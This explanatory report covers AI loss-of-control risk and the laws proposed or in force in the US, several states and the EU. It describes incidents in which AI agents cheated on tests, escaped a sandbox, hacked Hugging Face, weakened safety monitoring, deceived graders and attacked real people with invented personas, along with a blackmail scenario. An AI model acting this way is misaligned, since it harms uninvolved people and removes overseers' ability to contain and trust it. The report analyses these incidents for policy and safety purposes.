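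On 16 September 2026, a coalition argued for binding law in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They welcomed AI companies' voluntary steps towards openness but wrote that such steps go only as far as the companies allow. In their view, companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, so outsiders could not tell whether a company was keeping its own safety commitments. They wanted enforceable government standards and compulsory independent audits, with states remaining free to go further.

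A legal duty can force a company to disclose embarrassing information. It applies to careless companies as well as careful ones, so a firm that takes precautions has less reason to fear falling behind its competitors. But a law cannot make a model easier to understand. Nat Purser, whose research institute wants audits for all frontier developers, said that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). She meant this as a reason to act, but the same difficulty also limits what an auditor could find.

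### Where the parties stand

Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, called on 13 September for "decisive action now" to slow AI development. He pointed out that the companies' own chief executives had accepted the need, ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026) reported. But when an interviewer asked which restrictions he would support, he gave no details, according to NDTV's *US Lawmakers Agree AI Needs Regulation, Differ On How To Do It*.

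His vagueness matters more now because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Jeffries is due to become Speaker in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. As late as October, Jeffries had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority over the subject.

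Democrats also disagree about how far to go. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, wants to ban superintelligence and said in early December that AI development should be treated as a national emergency. Others want safety reviews or mandatory reporting. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said in September that Congress must act if Trump did not, but the step he demanded was a classified briefing, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

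Many Republicans do not share Trump's view that the danger is a hoax. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reported that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW they took AI's risks seriously. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, wanted a special session on AI, which Speaker Mike Johnson opposed. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that House Democrats asked Johnson to postpone the pre-election recess until members had passed safeguards. He argued that Congress needed more time to get the policy right.

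Josh Hawley, the Republican senator from Missouri, has gone furthest. He told a Senate hearing on 30 September that he did not know whether AI could destroy humanity, but he wanted to hold companies responsible when their agents crash a hospital's systems or shut down a bank, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He also rejected the antitrust exemption that Amodei had asked for and any role for companies in writing the rules. He therefore disagrees with both Trump, who wants few new rules, and the developers, who want to slow down together.

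### The bills before Congress

The main bills differ in whether the government would inspect frontier models, stop them in an emergency, ban some of them, or make companies pay for damage. None had become law by early December 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, covers most of them.

| Bill and main sponsors | What it would require | How it treats loss of control | Status in early December 2026 |
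|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025): Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Developers put advanced systems through a federal testing programme | Defines it by seven kinds of behaviour | No vote, though the sponsors pressed for one in September |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026): Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Safety plans, audits and incident reports, with emergency powers for the government | Makes it a reportable incident | Before House committees; Trahan has proposed changes |
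| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026): Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Developers keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models | Tries to preserve control in an emergency | Not passed; Lieu plans to press for it in 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026): Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | A ban on superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a federal safety agency exists | Uses resistance to shutdown in its definition of superintelligence | Introduced in both chambers; not passed |
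| AI Agent Accountability Act (2026): Hawley (Republican), Murphy (Democrat) | Developers and operators of agents become liable for hacking | Covers the damage, whether or not anyone intended it | Not passed |

All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who have waited longest for binding law, told congressional leaders in September that swarms of rogue agents had removed any doubt about the danger to computer networks and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a milder bill from the Democratic senator Mark Warner, which would set up a framework for testing models before deployment but leave incident reporting voluntary.

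The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the proposals. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office explains that the bill's duties grow with the size of the company. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A developer that also had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed outside body would continuously assess whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including for models it used only internally.

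The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by evading its developer's control, for example. If the outside body found that such a risk was imminent, it would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

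No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe. The act would therefore create a power to stop dangerous models but allow its use only through a procedure with written reasons and court review. Trump described no such procedure when he boasted of stopping Anthropic.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, calls the FRONTIER Act "a visibility bill at heart", which is fair because most of its duties concern what a company must reveal. The bill also has weak points. The outside body would judge safeguards acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a developer that expected enormous benefits could justify a large risk. The official in charge could raise the computing threshold but not lower it (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), so dangerous models could fall below it as developers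 learn to get the same abilities from less computing power.

It would also take effect slowly. If Trump signed it on 1 April 2027, officials would have until late September to write the rules for safety plans, and companies would have until April 2028 to publish the plans. The outside bodies would start later still, because the government would have to license them first. By then the months that Amodei warned about, March to September 2027, would be over.

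The AI Kill Switch Act is simpler. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor, does not want to slow AI down. He said that stewardship meant "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build", according to the same office's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*. A switch would help with a system that is still running on its developer's computers, but it would do little about one that had already copied itself elsewhere, which is the case people fear most.

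Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, think a ban is the only adequate answer. After Amodei's November essay, Casar wrote that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The strongest argument for a ban is that it does not rely on anyone recognising the last safe moment to stop. However, it is hard to define what to ban. Sanders and Casar's criteria for superintelligence include being able to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. AI already speeds up research, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face in July. The ban would therefore cover existing models if meeting any one criterion were enough, but it might come too late if a model had to meet all of them.

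Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, plans a narrower ban on models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal regulatory safeguards are in place. His bill would also make it a crime for company employees to disable technical safeguards.

Senators of both parties were negotiating a different approach in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could also block unsafe models and that federal rules would override state ones. A general duty can cover dangers that nobody thought to list, but companies would not know what counts as reasonable until an official or a judge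 told them.

Any of these bills will need Republican votes. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the Democrats will be four short. If every member voted, overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks sponsors could probably get 60 votes, but not a veto-proof majority unless they weaken the rules. He thinks both parties would probably back tighter controls on chip exports and a duty on companies to stop the theft of their models. He is less sure about incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches, though he sees signs that large majorities might support them. A bipartisan group is already working on another option and released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman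 Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### What California and New York require

California has the oldest frontier AI law in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

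These large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The plan must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Large developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

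Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. The law does not give any official the power to stop a model's release.

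New York's RAISE Act covers a similar group of companies to California's SB 53 and imposes similar transparency duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to the California law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

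Other states have added to this model. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's briefing. In 2026 California adopted two more laws, which will set up state-designated bodies to assess frontier models by 2028 and a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither law requires a kill switch, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill with that requirement in 2024.

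### The federal attempt to override the states

Trump and much of the technology industry want to replace such laws with a single national standard. They first tried through Congress, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order would also cut off states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In February 2026 the White House intervened against a Utah Republican's bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. White House officials wrote to a state senator that the bill was "unfixable",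 and it died in the state Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported.

On 20 March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". AP lists the White House's requests as protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and educating people about AI. None of these deals with loss of control. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides state laws such as Colorado's where they conflict.

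Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the main legal objection, made by Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC. He argues that a president cannot cancel state laws by order and that the commission has no authority to do so either. The objection is strong because an executive order does not itself bind a state legislature. The pressure may still have worked in Colorado, where Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the state's AI law when the state replaced it with a weaker one in May. However, the Colorado law dealt mainly with discrimination, and SB 53 remains in force.

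In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a broad draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have barred states for three years from regulating how AI models are developed, but not how they are used. Trahan's office wrote that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected, warning that companies would use the preemption clause to challenge other state laws in court.

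The two sponsors narrowed the preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers only in the areas of catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After the election, Trahan went further and on 19 November proposed "floor preemption", which would let a state keep any law more protective than the federal one. She had not published the full text by the end of November, and Congress had not agreed on preemption by 4 December.

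Supporters of a single national standard have a serious case. Matt Schruers, the head of the technology trade group CCIA, says that companies operating nationwide face conflicting duties, such as laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal information needed to do so. He also argued that states might define AI products differently, and that small firms that could not afford to comply might leave some states altogether (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Trahan has said that developers need "a single, clear national standard to build on" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

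The dangers are also national. A runaway system in California would threaten Texas too, and federal agencies have classified intelligence about cyberattacks that a state emergency office lacks. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House opposed, agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he wants states to keep their authority over matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

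The estimates of what the patchwork costs are less persuasive. CCIA's economist estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue based on his assumption that AI would be adopted faster. He also counted 131 state AI laws passed in 2025, but only a few states have frontier AI laws. Those laws are similar to one another and apply mainly to very large companies, so they put little burden on the small firms that Schruers worries about.

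Whether preemption would weaken protection depends on what replaces the state laws. The FRONTIER Act is stricter than SB 53 on audits, incident reports and emergency powers, so it would protect Californians better in those areas. Trump's March request included no comparable duties. A federal floor would let states respond to dangers that Congress had missed, but companies would get less of the uniformity they want, and courts would have to decide which state laws were "more protective".

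### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act addresses loss of control more directly than any American law now in force. It sets special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose risks could affect the whole EU market or society. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold.

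Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains how to comply. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess four risks: loss of control, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. The code lists causes of loss of control such as misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed.

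A company that signs the code decides in advance what level of each risk it would accept, checks whether the model stays within that level, and does not proceed if the model exceeds it. The code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are binding, and following the code is the easiest way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show by other means that it meets the same legal duties.

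The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to make models released before that date comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information and evaluate models, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw one. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, a much stronger reason to comply than California's $1 million per violation.

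The EU has postponed a different part of the Act, which covers "high-risk" uses of AI such as recruitment and credit scoring. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay those rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The delay does not affect the duties on loss of control.

### A break-in during a test

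Governments and US states still disagree about definitions and scope. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with European rules, warns that such details have often held up legislation. To see how much they matter, suppose a large developer is testing an unreleased model when an agent breaks out of the test environment, reaches the internet, gets into another company's server and copies files. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is small. The developer learns what happened at noon on Monday 1 March 2027.

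Under SB 53, the developer may not have to report the break-in. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it reaches the law's catastrophic scale, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer would, however, have to report the incident by 16 March if the agent deceived the developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the test was designed to provoke such deception. An agent that used an existing security gap without deceiving the developer would probably fall outside the rule.

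A company that follows the European code would probably have to report sooner. If it knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, it must send the AI Office a first report within five days, in this case by 6 March. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A company that had not signed the code would have only the Act's general duty to report "without undue delay".

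The developer might reply that the model was not yet on the market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before release, although signatories to the code are expected to track serious incidents throughout a model's life. The developer could also argue that a small theft of files was not "serious". If the AI Office accepted one of these arguments, the developer would not have to report the incident in Europe either.

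| | SB 53 | EU rules, for a company following the code | FRONTIER Act, if it were in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A new under secretary at the US Commerce Department |
| Is this break-in reportable? | Only if the agent deceived its developer in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk | Probably, if the breach was serious and the testing exclusion does not apply | Probably, as loss of control |
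| Deadline | 16 March | 6 March for the first report | Noon on 4 March |

The FRONTIER Act would close the gap in California's law because it counts loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt. But it does not define the term, so a company could argue that it never lost control of an agent it was able to switch off the same day.

The example resembles the attack on Hugging Face, which would not have counted as loss of control under SB 53 because it hurt nobody. Tech Policy Press' account of the attack also shows a problem that no reporting deadline solves. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72-hour reporting period would begin only when the developer had learned enough to believe an incident had occurred. A company that monitored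 its agents poorly would learn of incidents later and could lawfully report them later, unless the law also required it to monitor its agents.

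## How real and how near the danger is

How strict such duties should be depends on what an agent might do next. Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, while Amodei thought a misaligned swarm might do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. The best evidence for judging between them comes from two tests in July 2026, one at OpenAI and one at AISI, in which agents attacked real targets.

### The breach of Hugging Face

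OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in software. OpenAI (2026) ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, to see the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which customers can buy. Others ran on a more capable research model, which OpenAI never meant to release and which did most of the damage.

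Many agents looked for ways to cheat instead of solving the tasks. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they left notes for one another in an internal software service, found an unknown flaw in it, and used the flaw to reach the internet from 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July, using login details they found exposed online and more flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) put the number of agents involved at about 1,200. Greenblatt and his colleagues at METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, found that the agents had a general way of cheating within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

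The agents ran their own code on 41 of the worker programs that process data for Hugging Face's live service, gained administrator control of one group of its computers, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym, according to a later Hugging Face timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents also used four accounts on other companies' services.

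Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a monitoring system that uses AI to separate real alarms from false ones. Its staff then needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the commercial models they tried refused because their filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, instead.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. On 19 July OpenAI's security tools flagged odd activity in its own research network, where agents had gained administrator access. The next day investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack.

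OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June its staff traced an alert to agents using the software service as a message board, and decided they did not need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity knocked the service offline. OpenAI closed the flaws it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could still stop the agents. Within hours on 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created, and by 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with that family of models, although it found one more version running on 29 July. On the scale proposed by Stix and colleagues, the breach was probably a deviation, since people contained it and the damage was small, but containing it took a company-wide effort.

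OpenAI called the breach an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. The test included 198 tasks that no model had solved, and some may have been impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the discussion.

But OpenAI also found a less rare cause, which was that its earlier training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. Both habits became more common as training went on. The impossible tasks triggered them, and another hard task might too. The agents also tried to deceive the automatic graders, although OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

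### AISI's test of Mythos 5

AISI had its own incident later that month. It was comparing two simulated computer networks by setting seven models a hacking challenge in a total of 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model available only to selected organisations, took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

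In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people who pressed the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July and ended every run within an hour. They found no resulting harm. AISI had left the internet open to the agents, so they had not broken out of a sandbox. Still, AISI judged that several attacks had failed only narrowly, and that human vigilance rather than any technical barrier had stopped them.

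The set-up explains part of this behaviour. A mistake in the instructions led some agents to conclude that they could not solve the challenge within the rules, and nobody had told them to leave real people alone. Yet Mythos 5 also overstepped in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge legitimately. AISI could not say at first whether the model had understood that its targets were real.

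To find out, AISI replayed the scenario by giving Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far and letting it continue. In some replays, researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When the researchers asked the model whether an attack would be harmful, it often agreed that it would. When they let it carry on, it tended to reason, wrongly, that the target was simulated, which AISI called "motivated reasoning". Because correcting the mistake did not reduce the attacks, the finding weakens the defence that the model simply mistook the scenario for a simulation.

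Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Anthropic also ran replays from one particular point in the original run. Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Each replay began partway through a run that had already led to an attack, so the 83 per cent is not the chance that Mythos 5 will attack somebody when it starts a new task. The gap between models is more informative, and suggests that how a developer trains a model makes a large difference. However, AISI found that newer Claude models, which attacked less, also remarked more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising tests rather than from better conduct.

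### How common such behaviour is

Anthropic identified four other cases in which Claude got into real systems during cyber tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the connection live. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access and found no other case as serious. If the review was reliable, serious break-ins are very rare.

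Less serious misbehavior is much more common. In one AISI analysis of cyber tests, every model sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, which AISI took as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability.

In August AISI saw no clear indication of such behaviour outside tests, but that assessment is now out of date. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites while Anthropic staff were using it. The same month, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

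### AISI's letter to the prime minister

AISI's directors described what they thought all this might lead to in a letter to Burnham dated 29 November, which the government published the next day. The letter (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*) made three claims of differing certainty. The Straits Times quoted the main passages.

The first, which gives no date, is that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The second, which Burnham relied on, is that AI's capabilities "could" outrun human oversight, though AISI was "highly uncertain" about this. The third is that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is "no reliable evidence" that they will be adequate for substantially more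 capable systems.

The claim about safety techniques is the best supported, because it doesn't depend on a forecast. In July, a sandbox built by one of the richest AI companies failed to contain its agents, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its own test as it ran. But a lack of evidence that the techniques will work doesn't show that they will fail, so a politician who cites the letter as a prediction of disaster overstates it.

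AISI also estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete by itself was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Over a year, the length almost triples if it doubles every eight months and grows more than fivefold if it doubles every five. AISI said the strongest models released since February were improving even faster.

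These figures measure how much damage an agent could do, not how likely it is to try. AISI's finding on cheating suggests that agents don't necessarily become more likely to try as they become more capable. But if that likelihood stays the same while their ability grows fivefold, the rare failures become more dangerous each year.

### How much AI research AI now does

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. In a securities filing reported by Infobae in October 2026, the company said that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures are probably accurate, because a company can get into legal trouble for false statements in a securities filing. But they measure only the amount of code, and a model can write a great deal of code that adds little.

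Anthropic published a more relevant measure in September, in a post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic had its own models rate the work, so the estimate depends on their judgment of who contributed what. An error in that judgment could change the estimated share a lot, but the error would have to change greatly between February and August to account for such a large rise.

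Neither figure shows how much faster research is going as a result. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year comes closest. That is far less than the 45-fold increase in code, though the two figures cover different periods. The difference suggests that writing code was only one limit on progress, and that others, such as computing power or deciding which experiments to run, remain.

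Doubling the pace is nevertheless a large change. If safety research has not also become twice as fast, the time available for it has in effect halved. Anthropic had not reached recursive self-improvement by August, when people still led about three-quarters of the work, down from nearly all of it six months earlier.

### The sceptics' case

Several details of the incidents support Jensen Huang's complaint about alarmism, which needs more than his own word because his company sells chips.

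In both July tests, people had asked the agents to hack and had turned off the usual filters, and some tasks were impossible or seemed so. The agents used forbidden means to pursue the goal they had been given, but nothing in OpenAI's or AISI's account suggests that they wanted power for its own sake. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people were lumping together different kinds of failure, and that the incidents shared a lack of monitoring. On this view, the remedy is competent security. OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by taking its alert of 27 June more seriously, without slowing the development of any model.

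OpenAI's later experiments also suggest that ordinary technical safeguards greatly reduce the danger. Agents were more than a hundred times less likely to break into systems during ExploitGym when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software that its customers' agents run with. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in them.

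Sceptics can also point to earlier warnings. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model had threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. Much of the coverage left out that they had built the scenario to produce blackmail and had closed off the alternatives. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reported that AISI itself criticised this kind of research that year. AISI found that many such studies relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, and compared them with 1970s research that had read too much into apes' use of sign language. David Sacks called the method "flawed" and "effectively designed to grab headlines". The researchers replied that an extreme test shows what a model can do, even if it shows little about what the model usually does.

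Some more careful studies have found nothing alarming. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and confirmed no cases. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, which are now well behind the frontier, so the result is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

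Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan gave the most considered version of the sceptics' case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, accept that its dangers are real, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. A hospital or a ministry, for example, needs years to reorganise its work around a new tool, however good the tool is.

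They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. ExploitGym is the first kind of task, because an attack on a program either works or doesn't. Seizing lasting control of a company or a country would be the second kind, because there would be no answer to check against and opponents would adapt. Mythos 5 failed at a small open-ended task when it tried to win over a suspicious maintainer. Anthropic's 45-fold increase in code, compared with a twofold increase in progress, also fits their argument.

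Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument is strongest against predictions that AI will soon transform the economy, or that automated research must end in superintelligence. It is weaker against the danger that Amodei described. Organisations can decide how quickly to adopt AI, but Hugging Face never adopted OpenAI's agents. The agents got in through flaws in its software, and took days rather than years. The three writers answer that societies should become more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Hugging Face is a good example of such resilience, because it detected and removed the agents before it knew whose they were. Their position therefore supports a great deal of public action, and lends little support to the view that the danger is a hoax.

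The argument about missing monitoring is also limited, because developers first run their most capable models in their own laboratories, often in tests that require removing the filters. OpenAI gives customers the safeguards that worked so well in its later experiments, but it had turned them off in its own laboratory. Ordinary security mistakes are part of the danger if well-funded experts make them.

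### From exceeding instructions to losing control

The incidents show that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions in the real world, harm or try to harm people unconnected to the task, and work together to do it, and that a company can fail to notice for days. This is enough to refute the claim that every warning about runaway AI is invented.

The OpenAI and AISI incidents do not show a lasting loss of control, because each organisation stopped its agents once it knew what was going on. METR had reached a similar judgment a few months earlier, after Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models. According to URIBurner's summary of METR's findings, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without the company's permission, but could not have made them robust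 against people actively trying to shut them down. METR left out indirect ways of undermining human control, so its judgment does not cover the gradual loss that the Institute for Security and Technology considers more likely.

The incidents also don't show that AI could cause human extinction. To do so, an agent would need to persist against determined opposition for a long time, with abilities that nobody has observed. People who fear this outcome are extrapolating from growing capabilities and weak safety techniques. Their reasoning may be right, but a break-in at a software company is only slight evidence for its last steps.

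Better evidence could move reasonable people on either side.

| Question | What should worry a sceptic | What should reassure someone who is alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Can people stop an agent? | An agent keeps running after skilled staff have tried to shut it down | Capable agents repeatedly fail to get out when independent testers try to help them |
| Do ordinary safeguards work? | A released model carries out a serious attack with its safeguards on | Outsiders confirm OpenAI's hundredfold reduction, and it holds for newer models |
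| Is training making models behave better? | More capable models overstep more often, or start to deceive human reviewers | They overstep less, even when they cannot tell that they are in a test |
| Is AI research running away from people? | Progress becomes several times faster while staff lead less and less of the work | AI does more of the work, but progress stays near its current pace |

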